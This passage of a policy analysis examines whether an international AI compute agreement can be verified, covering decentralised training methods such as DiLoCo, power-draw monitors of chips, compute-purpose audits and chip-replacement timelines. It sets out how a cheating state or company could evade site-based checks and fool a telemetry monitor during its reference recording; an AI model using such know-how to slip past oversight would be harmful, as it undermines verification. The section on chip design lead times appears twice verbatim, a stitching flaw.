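In the simplest version, the new shared model is θ − ηΔ, where η sets the size of the update. With η = 1, this is the average of all the copies. DiLoCo also carries over part of the previous rounds' updates, which gave better results.

A run of N steps now needs N/H exchanges instead of N, so traffic between sites falls by a factor of H. With H = 500, the exchanges in the DeepSeek-V3 example would take about 10 years instead of 5,000. If the sites also shortened each number they send from 32 bits to 4, the exchanges would take a little over a year. Small companies and universities often have much faster connections than homes do.

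### What it costs in quality

The copies diverge between exchanges, so DiLoCo doesn't produce quite the same model as ordinary training. In the main 2023 experiment, eight groups of chips trained a model with 150 million parameters and synchronised every 500 steps. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, against 15.30 for ordinary training with the same data and computing power. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Synchronising every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9%. All the models were tiny, with at most 400 million parameters.

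Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) tested DiLoCo on models with up to 10 billion parameters in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. With eight copies of the model, loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for their smallest model and 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion parameters. With two copies, DiLoCo did slightly better than ordinary training at 2.4, 4 and 10 billion. With four copies, loss was 0.18% higher at 4 billion parameters and 0.29% higher at 10 billion, so the penalty may not keep shrinking as models grow. They predicted the settings for the two largest models instead of tuning them, which may have affected the comparison.

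Small differences in loss can represent a lot of computing power. Epoch AI estimates from these results that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the trend continued, a run over 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as one in a single data centre, though that is a very long extrapolation. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, about one year of progress would offset this penalty, so it would delay a secret project more than prevent it.

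### Streaming and Decoupled DiLoCo

The original DiLoCo sends the whole model in one burst, and the chips wait while it travels. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025), sites send the model in pieces at different times, keep training while the pieces travel, and compress each number to 4 bits. They need about one hundredth of the bandwidth that ordinary training does.

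In simulations of models with 1 to 100 billion parameters, training designed for separate sites kept the chips busy 95% of the time with links of 1 to 5 gigabits a second. Ordinary training needed links of 100 to 300 gigabits a second to do the same. Larger models did not need faster links, because the computation between exchanges grows faster with model size than the amount of data to send.

Decoupled DiLoCo, released in April 2026, lets sites train without keeping pace with each other. A central program merges whatever updates have arrived, and a site that fails or falls behind catches up later. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, found that the method matched ordinary training on models with up to 9 billion parameters. In their simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, Decoupled DiLoCo spent 88% of the time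 on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could continue on the surviving chips.

The method has also worked over real distances. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing connections between data centres can provide. Google also mixed two generations of its chips in one run without losing quality. This matters for an agreement because older chips would stay useful for longer if developers could combine them with newer ones.

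People did most of this work, but it is the kind of research that AI systems can increasingly do. DiLoCo's central component is an optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the model. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* describes 153 attempts by 18 AI models, working alone, to improve the optimiser for a small language model. The best, Claude Fable 5, closed 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record. The contest didn't involve separate sites, so it shows only that AI systems have some of the relevant skill.

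### One owner with several sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two situations that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several of its sites. In decentralised training, many independent contributors lend their chips, and ideally nobody is in charge. The methods overlap, but a verifier would face very different problems, because a volunteer network may lack the address, contracts and chip supplier that a company with ten data centres has.

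Training a frontier model at more than one site is already normal. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, although neither company has published the distances between its sites. Developers split training mainly because it is easier to find a few hundred megawatts of electricity in each of several places than several gigawatts in one.

Companies that can afford dedicated fibre don't need DiLoCo. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a plan for a 10-gigawatt distributed training run (in Kryś and colleagues' sense of "distributed") across 23 sites in the eastern United States. About 4,800 km of fibre would connect the sites, which would synchronise at every training step.

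Distance is a minor problem, because light needs about 24 milliseconds to cross the network in fibre and each training step would take about 5 seconds. The amount of data to send is a bigger problem, since the imagined model has 72 trillion parameters. Even so, the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and would add at most 5 days to a 100-day run. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get enough power, because a run spread over many sites needs more permits and has more points of failure.

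This plan wouldn't hide the sites, because even the smallest would draw 300 megawatts, 30 times the size at which satellites reliably detect a data centre. Sites this large are hard to miss even during construction. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, takes a few thousand workers about two years to build and needs an area larger than 450 soccer fields.

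Governments also have good reasons to want distributed training. *Pooling Europe's compute*, a RAND report by Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), recommends that Europe prepare for it because the continent's chips are in clusters that are each too small for frontier work. Europe had about an eleventh of the United States' computing capacity at the beginning of 2026, and distributed training would let it pool that capacity without adding chips. European governments might therefore resist a broad version of the ban on distributed training research in MIRI's draft agreement. The ban would also come too late to withdraw the methods that Google has already published.

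### Many contributors over the internet

Decentralised runs are much smaller. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes the first 10-billion-parameter model trained collaboratively across the world, in a run that used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Thirty providers on three continents contributed, with up to 14 groups of chips active at once. DiLoCo and lower-precision numbers cut the traffic between groups 400-fold.

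Later models in the INTELLECT series moved away from decentralised pretraining. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) applied reinforcement learning, which needs less communication, to an existing model, and more than 800 contributing machines generated the attempts it learned from. Kryś and colleagues note that it seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though the decentralised method may not be the cause. Prime Intellect, the company behind the series, is committed to decentralised training, but it then trained its most ambitious model, the larger INTELLECT-3, on a single cluster because that was more convenient.

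The largest decentralised run described here is Covenant-72B, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, published in March. The model has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the total was

6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

or about half of MIRI's ceiling of 10^24. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with no more than 20 at a time. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and an automatic scoring system rejected bad or copied work. Participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were busy 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1 had needed 8.3 minutes per exchange for a model a seventh of the size.

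Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which trained on nearly twice as many tokens. It did worse on several other tests. Training data have improved since LLaMA 2 came out in 2023, so the comparison can't show how much the decentralised method reduced quality. Still, the Covenant-72B training run shows that strangers can train a large, working model over ordinary internet connections.

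In July, Avraham and colleagues reported training a model with 8.6 billion parameters on much weaker hardware. The run lasted 40 days and used 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards. Participants constantly joined and left, and each held only part of the model. Per unit of computing power, the run achieved 63% as much training as an H100 data centre would have. By the same rule of six operations, it used about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a twentieth of the compute used for Covenant-72B. Still, a registry limited to data-centre chips would miss consumer cards like these.

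### How far behind the frontier they are

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4. But their compute had grown about 20x a year since 2020, compared with 5x a year at the frontier. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five and a half years.

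Epoch AI doubts that decentralised networks will catch up with the frontier this decade, mainly because volunteers would struggle to assemble enough chips. It doesn't expect slow connections to be the main obstacle. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, had enough raw speed for a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin's network represents about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money could pay for AI hardware capable of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. These examples suggest that decentralised networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

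The two runs from 2026 are consistent with this caution. Epoch AI estimated that the largest earlier runs used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Covenant-72B falls within that range and the July run falls below it, so neither continues the growth of 20x a year.

However, the gap to the largest frontier model matters less if an agreement sets a fixed cap on training compute. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, at most about 200 times what Covenant-72B used. A decentralised run about twice the size of Covenant-72B's would cross MIRI's ceiling. A volunteer project is unlikely to build the world's most capable model, but it could break a strict agreement fairly soon.

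### Why tracking chips matters more than finding buildings

A government that wanted to cheat could use the same methods with its own chips and staff. In simulations, Rahman (2026), *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, found that training split over unregistered sites could cross current and proposed compute thresholds, though at a higher cost than ordinary training. The simulations extrapolate from much smaller experiments, and nobody has publicly trained a frontier-scale model this way. But the finding is strong enough that an agreement shouldn't rely on spotting large buildings to detect large training runs.

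In Transformer's 2025 article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz were less worried. They argued that only around a dozen companies owned enough computing power to train a frontier model, even across several locations. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies already keep records of who rents large amounts of computing. That argument still holds. The article also suggested that building huge fibre links would reveal a secret network. Google's 12-billion-parameter run needed no new links, which makes this argument much weaker, at least for models of that size.

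Rahman works at MIRI, which has since changed its draft agreement. MIRI had assumed that connections slower than 25 gigabits a second were impractical for training a dangerous model, so it set the draft's threshold for links between chips at that speed. The rule about chips that work together over a network was hard to enforce, because an inspector who found one small site might not have been able to prove that it was part of a larger training run.

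According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the new rule also covers any group of chips with more memory than 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and forces the violator to use five times as many sites. The limit suits today's chips and training methods, so the agreement's technical body would have to keep reviewing it.

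MIRI relies on several other safeguards. Registering nearly all existing chips at the start would leave few for a secret network. Every site needs technicians to install and maintain the hardware, and any technician might report the site, especially if the agreement protected whistleblowers. Inspectors could also demand to visit a suspicious site, and evidence there might lead them to the others. Rahman adds forensic accounting, which could trace payments for the chips.

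MIRI concludes that a cheater would be very unlikely to succeed in hiding a training run spread over many sites. This is convincing for a frontier-scale run, which would involve a great many sites and people, but less so for a run slightly above 10^24 FLOP, which needs far fewer.

Spreading out a run therefore makes each site less conspicuous, but it doesn't help evade checks that count the total number of chips. The run needs at least as many chips, and usually more because it is less efficient.

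| Check | Effect of spreading out the training | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds applied to each site | Much weaker | Each site does only part of the run |
| Satellite images and power monitoring | Weaker, except for the very largest runs | Small sites look like ordinary data centres |
| Limits on the speed of links between sites | Much weaker | DiLoCo needs about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth |
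| Cloud companies' customer records | Weaker unless companies share them | Each company sees only its own part |
| Chip registry, with tracking from the factory | Still works | The run needs at least as many chips |
| Location checks | Still work for registered chips | Each chip replies for itself, wherever it is |
| Usage meters | Still work if one body adds up the totals | Splitting a run doesn't reduce its operations |
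| Re-running declared training | Still works, with more records | The inspector also needs the updates that arrived from other sites |

The last check may be easier than it sounds. Douillard, Rush and colleagues designed Decoupled DiLoCo to log the order of events during training so that engineers can replay a run exactly. An inspector could use the same records at declared sites if the developer handed over complete logs.

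Stopping a decentralised run would be harder than stopping one with a single owner. Kryś and colleagues warn that a true peer-to-peer network, in which the participants' computers coordinate directly, would have no central point where a government could intervene. They knew of no fully decentralised network in 2025. They also think export controls on chips will stay useful, because decentralised training changes where computing happens without reducing the amount developers need.

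The checks that still work when training is spread over many sites depend on the chip registry, which would have to be far more complete than any current record. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP takes 32,000 H100s at one site. Epoch AI's 1.5-fold penalty for using eight sites would raise that to about 48,000, roughly a quarter of 1% of the world's frontier AI chips. Smugglers are thought to have taken more than nine times that many into China in 2024 and 2025. Governments would have to find the chips already sold, and their number grows with every month of sales before an agreement begins.

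## Whether a checker can still tell what a chip is doing as training methods change

A checker with a complete registry would know where every chip is, but not what the chips are doing. The same H100 can be used to train a model in the morning, serve customers in the afternoon and run experiments overnight, and an agreement may allow one of these uses and forbid another. Workload classification means telling such uses apart. David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger and not an expert, makes the sound point in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools for this aren't ready to deploy, so a treaty that paused training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. With better tools, the data centres could reopen for permitted work.

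A checker might be able to measure the difference between training and inference because they are different operations. Measurement may not be enough to check whether a chip's use complies with a rule about purpose, since research and customer service can involve the same operation.

| Activity | Operation on the chip | Under a cap on training compute | Under a limit on research's share of computing |
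|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a new model | Training | Counts | Counts |
| Generating attempts for reinforcement learning | Inference | Counts only if the rule says so | Counts |
| Answering customers | Inference | Doesn't count | Counts only if the company trains on the conversations |
| An AI agent designing a better training method | Inference | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Training a filter that detects misuse | Training | Counts | Doesn't count if it makes no model more capable |

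### What a checker can measure

In ordinary training, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange gradients, so their power draw rises and falls in step. During inference, power draw varies with customers' requests. A sensor outside the chip can record these patterns without access to any code.

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to classify a chip's work by its power draw if a state was trying to cheat. They expected temporary access to the code to help by giving inspectors correctly labelled examples. Researchers have since made progress. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier meant to detect hidden training from a chip's telemetry. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) draws on five-second recordings of a chip's power use, 930 genuine and 680 adversarial,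 which cover 17 AI models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI.

The most detailed results come from *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026). Kimpson recorded the current flowing into a chip for 23.4 hours and fitted a statistical model only to the permitted work, inference and idle time. The model raised an alarm when the current differed from the pattern for permitted work. It flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with permitted inference, the model caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

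This design handles new training methods better than a search for known signs of training would. The monitor doesn't rely on recognizing training, so an unfamiliar method should still trigger it, as long as it draws current differently from permitted work.

However, the monitor needs the permitted work to stay the same. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference recording, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A company that changed its inference software every month might need a new recording each time. Each recording would be an opportunity to cheat, because if the operator secretly trains a model while making it, the monitor can later miss hidden training entirely. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings.

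One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would also add up to about 1,100 an hour in a data centre with 10,000 chips. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would set off alarms on many chips for weeks. But Kimpson's results come from a single chip, and nobody has yet shown that the method works across a whole data centre.

The contents of a chip's memory are another clue to whether it is doing training or inference. Training with Adam, a common optimiser, takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips store gradients and running averages as well as the model. Inference takes about 2 bytes per parameter, plus some working memory for each conversation. For a model with 70 billion parameters, training therefore needs about 1,120 gigabytes, or at least 14 H100s, while inference needs about 140 gigabytes plus the working memory, or at least 2 H100s.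 A secure processor like the one in the FlexHEG design could save snapshots of the memory and compare them with the declared work. Optimisers that store less would make the difference smaller.

A checker can also misjudge a model's training compute by relying on its size in memory. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. A checker who assumed it used all of them would overestimate its training compute about 18-fold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that such designs raise the question of which computation a rule should count.

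Reading the declared code is the check that depends least on current training methods, because a competent reader can tell that a program trains a model even if the method is new. But the checker still needs evidence that the chips ran that code.

### Fast links inside, slow links outside

The most promising way Scher and Thiergart describe to separate training from inference is to limit the speed of data links between groups of chips. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips. Links inside a group would stay fast, while links to the outside would be just fast enough to carry text. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need physical access to the hardware but wouldn't have to see any code.

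Consider a group of 128 H100s running a model with 70 billion parameters. Inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token. At half speed, the group performs 6.4 × 10^16 operations a second, so it can produce at most

6.4 × 10^16 / (2 × 7 × 10^10) ≈ 460,000 tokens a second

At four bytes per token, this text needs a link of about 15 megabits a second. At 16 bits per parameter, a gradient for the same model is about 1.1 × 10^12 bits and would take 21 hours to send over that link. Ordinary pretraining sends a gradient after every step, so a run with 100,000 steps would take more than 230 years just to send the gradients.

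Methods such as DiLoCo, which can work with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, would reduce the time these exchanges take to a little over two years. Inspectors could then tighten the bandwidth limit, because chips generate text much less efficiently than the calculation assumes. If the group produced a tenth as much text, a link of 1.5 megabits a second would be enough, and the exchanges would again take more than 20 years.

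The group must also be too small to do the forbidden training alone. At half their peak speed, 128 H100s would need about 50 years for a run of 10^26 FLOP but only six months for 10^24, so MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 would require much smaller groups. Even under a higher ceiling, the right size depends on algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency improved sixfold a year for two years, a capability that would take one group 50 years to reach today would take it about 1.4 years.

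### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

In reinforcement learning, chips run inference to generate the model's attempts. Generating them can take more chip time than updating the model, even though it needs fewer operations per token.

Suppose generating a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, but the chips run at 10% of their peak speed when generating and 40% when training. Generation then takes 57% of the chip time. If the developer discards half of the attempts before training, the share rises to 73%. These speeds are illustrative, but they show how inference could take up most of the chip time in a training run.

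Such a chip sends out text, which a limit on data links has to let through. Its power draw and memory use may also look like those of a chip that serves customers. A classifier that labels the work as inference would identify the operation correctly but miss that its purpose is training. More generally, a check that relies on a by-product of current training methods stops working when developers adopt methods without it.

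Some signs of training would remain. A smaller group of chips must still update the model, and the chips that generate attempts need the new weights. Even at 8 bits per parameter, sending a model with 70 billion parameters takes about ten hours at 15 megabits a second. Inspectors could treat frequent deliveries of new weights as a warning, although companies also update the models that serve customers.

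*Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*, from the research organisation GovAI, distinguishes between inference for users of a finished model and inference during training. A large increase in inference for users could undermine training-compute thresholds, because a model can perform better without further training by working longer on each answer. The report finds the effects of inference during training harder to predict. In one possible loop, a model uses a lot of computing to produce an answer, developers train it to produce answers of that quality directly, and the improved model repeats the process. Much of the computing in such a loop could be inference.

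A company can also make inference part of training after the fact. If it trains a model in June on conversations from March, no measurement in March could have revealed that those conversations would become training data. A checker would need records that connect the conversations to the June training run.

A limit on pretraining loss wouldn't fully solve the problem either. As Kaplan notes, pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so the limit would miss much of the progress made in that stage, when it is also hardest to tell what a chip is doing.

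*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that most proposed hardware mechanisms are for monitoring training. It says that a checker can currently distinguish training from inference, but that this may become harder as the two converge. It finds that nobody has yet worked out a comprehensive way to govern inference.

### Inference-only chips

A checker would have less to monitor if some chips could not train models. An inference-only chip would run finished models but lack something training needs, such as high-precision arithmetic, enough memory for gradients or fast links to other chips. These chips have a lead time of at least two years, and Scher and Thiergart include them among the mechanisms whose development must start early.

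Chip makers already design hardware for particular parts of inference. *the case for more fine grained tracking of compute for ai*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of Nvidia's Rubin CPX platform, which uses disaggregated inference: one kind of hardware processes the prompt and another generates the answer. But a commercial designer only has to make a chip good at inference, while a chip for an agreement must also be bad at training, even when a government with skilled engineers tries to train on it.

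The designer must therefore guess how developers will train models years later. Leaving high-precision arithmetic out of a chip would once have been a good way to prevent training, but developers have since moved much of the work from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and even 8-bit ones. Some researchers also study training methods that use only forward passes, the same operation used for inference. These methods have generally been too inefficient for pretraining large models, but automated research might improve them. If it did so after the chips were in use, governments couldn't change the silicon to block them.

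Inference-only chips also wouldn't stop progress that already relies on inference. Developers could still use them to generate the attempts that reinforcement learning trains on, and to run AI systems that do research. The chips would therefore suit an agreement against large pretraining runs much better than one meant to slow research.

### An audit of what the computing was for

A checker could ask the company what a job is for and audit its answer, instead of working out the purpose from physical signals. On 17 November 2026, Dean and Larsen published a proposal for doing this.

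1. The company logs every job as research, inference for customers, inference for the company itself, or monitoring.
2. Records connect related jobs. For example, the entry for an experiment identifies the AI agent that started it, and the entry for a customer conversation states whether the company trained on it.
3. AI systems and people classify the jobs by whether they help make models more capable. The company also converts hours on different chips into one unit and estimates how much hardware was idle.
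4. The company publishes the results, perhaps every two weeks. It includes an estimated error rate and describes about 30 projects that it classified as not improving capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to their computing.
5. An independent auditor verifies the report.

Capabilities research is a broad category that includes experiments, training, preparing data, and any internal inference that supports them. It also includes customer conversations that feed back into training, which account for 2 of the 66 percentage points in Dean and Larsen's example of a company before the limit.

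Random samples can reveal disguised work if people can recognise it. In the example after the limit, research that doesn't improve capabilities takes 11% of the company's computing. If a tenth of this was really capabilities research, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including some of it. If only a hundredth was, the chance would be 26% for one sample, but about 95% over ten reports, which cover 20 weeks. Larger samples would find it sooner.

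Keeping the error to about 6% would take measures beyond these steps. That figure is an estimate, not a trial result. Dean and Larsen say they published quickly and are not very confident in any single detail.

If the 6% refers to all of a company's computing, a company that reports 15% for capabilities research might use 21%, or 1.4 times the cap. Under the square-root rule in Cotra's model, its methods would improve about 18% faster than the cap is meant to allow. If AI systems did all the research, its methods could improve 40% faster. Either error would weaken a slowdown, but the slowdown would still have some value.

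The audit would be harder to trust under an agreement between states. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their reports in a form that makes misreporting costly, such as financial disclosures. That may deter a company's directors, but a government that has decided to cheat can order the company to keep a false log. A rival state would want evidence from the hardware that the logged jobs were the ones that ran.

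### When AI agents do the research

Other proposals need similar classifications. IFP wants governments to identify which automated research activities could pose severe risks and to encourage companies, above some threshold, to move resources to applications, safety research or making society more resilient. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* begins with a simpler option, a temporary pause on improving frontier models. One way to enforce it would be to require companies to use all their computing power for customer inference. The checker would then have to know who is using the model, because a company's own research agents also run as inference.

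Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities research is hard to define. Westover and Sheffield want a definition that reasonable experts would apply consistently and that would still slow AI progress if companies relabelled their work. They also treat activities that need little computing as negligible.

In one respect, automation makes such a definition easier to apply, because an AI agent's thinking runs on chips and can be logged, unlike a human researcher's. When an agent comes up with a better training method, the company's log contains the chip-hours, the model and perhaps the whole conversation. The log can also connect the agent to any experiments it starts. An auditor who finds that an agent launched 200 training experiments can easily infer its purpose.

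Agents that start no experiments are difficult to classify. One might spend a week reading papers and deriving a better optimiser, while another spends the week on a mathematical problem for a customer. Both produce text and equations, perhaps with the same model, and the solution to the customer's problem might also be useful for training AI. An auditor would have to read the work and judge where the results could lead.

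People couldn't read all of the output. Even at a tenth of the maximum rate calculated above, a group of 128 H100s would produce about 46,000 tokens a second, enough to occupy more than 8,000 people reading without a break. Auditors would have to work from samples and use AI systems for most of the classification. Two rival governments would then have to trust the same AI system, or each use its own and find a way to settle disagreements.

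Efficiency gains also weaken the assumption that small activities don't matter. If an agent could make an important discovery with a thousandth of the computing it needs today, the work could fall within the audit's margin of error. The category would still be meaningful, but limiting its share of computing would slow progress less.

A rule could instead limit which models may do research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, compares caps on research computing with rules that would allow AI research only by models that are at least a certain number of months old or below a fixed level of capability. They consider caps about as good or slightly better, and would prefer to combine the two. Identifying a model is easier than judging the purpose of its work, because a checker can compare its weights with those of an approved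 model. But if newer models may still serve customers, someone must make sure that the customers' work doesn't include AI research whose results reach the company. Lifland therefore thinks that such rules would also need verified reports of how companies use their computing.

If checkers could recognise training but not research, an agreement could delay training without slowing research. Lifland warns that this would build up a stock of unused methods, which he calls a "software overhang". Progress could then come in a sudden burst when large training runs resumed, and rivals might steal the methods in the meantime.

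### Whether re-running survives new methods

One reply is that a checker who re-runs declared work doesn't need to recognise when a chip is training. A new training method changes what the company declares but not how the checker compares the results. Reinforcement learning poses no extra difficulty, because the declaration would cover both the model's attempts at tasks and the adjustments to the model.

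A checker can re-run a declared job, and a successful repeat is evidence that the declared program really produced the declared result. Power draw and traffic patterns show only what a job resembles. Re-running is therefore more likely than any classifier trained on today's workloads to keep working as automated research changes training methods.

New methods could still make it more expensive to check work by repeating it. An AI agent might search the web, exchange messages with other agents and use software that changes from day to day. To repeat its work, the checker would need records, kept by the company from the start, of every reply the agent received and of the random choices the model made. Scher and Thiergart also call it "a tall order" to build a data centre that both sides trust to repeat secret work without leaking it.

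Repeating a declared job and getting the same result doesn't establish that the work was safe. Suppose a company declares that an agent spent 500 chip-hours improving how its software loads data, and the checker repeats the job and gets the same result. The declaration was true, but the new code might also make a dangerous model cheaper to train. To find out, the checker would have to judge the code and test what it can do. An agreement could reduce the need for such judgement by allowing only listed kinds of work, but this would delay harmless new uses until both sides had approved them.

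Re-running also can't show what undeclared chips did. Lifland separates checking that visible computing follows the claimed allocation from making sure that no computing is hidden. A company could pass every re-run at its declared data centres while running AI researchers on hidden chips elsewhere.

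## Whether new chips or broken safeguards would come before the hardware can be replaced

A company can pass every check at its declared data centres and still run AI researchers on chips that nobody is monitoring. These could be legacy chips sold before the verification feature existed, chips from an unmonitored production line, or registered chips whose safeguards an attacker has broken. How serious these problems become depends on whether governments can replace or upgrade the hardware before research undermines it.

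### From design to factory

Nvidia releases a new generation of AI chips about every two years. Blackwell came out in late 2024 and Rubin in 2026, and Feynman is planned for 2028. A verification feature that isn't ready for one generation may have to wait two years for the next. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that engineers must therefore start work on a mechanism before a policy needs it. MIRI allows two to five years for developing secure on-chip mechanisms.

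Once a design is final, making the chips takes about five months from blank wafer to finished product, according to Epoch AI. Building a factory takes much longer. TSMC began building its first advanced plant in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024.

The slowest step is developing the lithography machines that print circuits on wafers. ASML delivered its first extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) prototypes in 2006, but chip makers didn't begin mass production with EUV machines until around 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. Epoch AI thinks China's own advanced machines probably won't be ready until after 2030.

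| Step | Rough time | What mainly limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Change the firmware on chips in use | Months | Programming, testing and getting owners to install it |
| Design and test a secure chip | 2 to 5 years | Engineering work and rounds of test chips |
| Make a batch of a finished design | 5 months | Physical processing and packaging |
| Build a factory and reach volume production | 3 to 4 years | Construction, equipment and yield (the share of chips that work) |
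| Develop a new kind of lithography machine | A decade or more | Optics, light sources and specialised suppliers |

### From design to factory

Nvidia releases a new generation of AI chips about every two years. Blackwell came out in late 2024 and Rubin in 2026, and Feynman is planned for 2028. A verification feature that isn't ready for one generation may have to wait two years for the next. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that because of such lead times, engineers can't wait until a policy needs a mechanism to start work on it. MIRI allows two to five years for developing secure on-chip mechanisms.

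Once a design is final, making the chips takes about five months from blank wafer to finished product, according to Epoch AI. Building a factory takes much longer. TSMC began building its first advanced plant in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024.

The slowest step is developing the lithography machines that print circuits on wafers. ASML delivered its first extreme-ultraviolet prototypes in 2006, and chip makers began mass production with them only around 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. Epoch AI thinks China's own advanced machines probably won't be ready until after 2030.

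| Step | Rough time | What mainly limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Change the firmware on chips in use | Months | Programming, testing and getting owners to install it |
| Design and test a secure chip | 2 to 5 years | Engineering work and rounds of test chips |
| Make a batch of a finished design | 5 months | Physical processing and packaging |
| Build a factory and reach volume production | 3 to 4 years | Construction, equipment and yield (the share of chips that work) |
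| Develop a new kind of lithography machine | A decade or more | Optics, light sources and specialised suppliers |

### Which steps AI speeds up

AI already helps with several parts of chip design. Google has used AlphaChip, a system that arranges the blocks of a chip, on several generations of its own AI chips, though outside researchers dispute how much better it is than ordinary software. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that another system, AlphaEvolve, had found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised. Tests confirmed that the simpler circuit still gave correct results, and Google planned to use it in an upcoming AI chip. This kind of testing takes up much of a design team's time, because engineers can't patch a fault in a finished chip.

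AI can also design whole processors, though so far only modest ones. In June 2025, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences described QiMeng, a system that designs processors automatically. They compared its second processor to the Arm Cortex-A53, a 2012 design for phones.

Faster design speeds up the whole process by a smaller factor, because test chips still take time to make. Suppose a secure chip takes 24 months, with 14 months of engineering and two batches of test chips at five months each. If AI makes the engineering ten times faster, the total falls to about 11 months, so the project is only about twice as fast. Better simulation might make one batch of test chips unnecessary, but a government that relies on the chip to enforce a treaty would probably want more physical testing.

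Factories benefit less from AI. It can look for patterns in defects and suggest changes, but engineers must then process more wafers to test them. AI can't do much to speed up construction or the delivery of machines.

AI could affect an agreement sooner by improving the software that makes existing chips usable. Huawei's programming software is much less mature than Nvidia's. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI notes that the choice of inference software can change performance more than tenfold on identical hardware.

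Fixing Huawei's software is programming work, at which AI systems are already strong. If they fixed it, every Ascend chip would become more useful, perhaps within months, without any new factories or chips. A registry that lists chips by their rated speed would not show the change.

### How long legacy chips remain a problem

Let s be the factor by which the world's total AI computing power grows each year. If every new chip carries the verification feature and nobody retires any old ones, then after t years legacy chips make up

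1/s^t

of the total. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts growth in computing capacity at 2.6x in a year, in a finding dated 18 November 2026. At that rate, legacy chips fall to 38% of the total after one year, 15% after two and 5.7% after three.

The count starts only when the new chips begin shipping, so if design takes two years, every chip sold in those two years is also a legacy chip. The table compares the share of legacy chips with the number of H100s needed to reach, in 90 days, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP when design begins.

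| Years since design began | Legacy share of computing power | H100s needed if efficiency grows 3x a year | H100s needed at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 100% | 3,600 | 890 |
| 3 | 38% | 1,200 | 150 |
| 4 | 15% | 400 | 25 |
| 5 | 5.7% | 130 | 4 |

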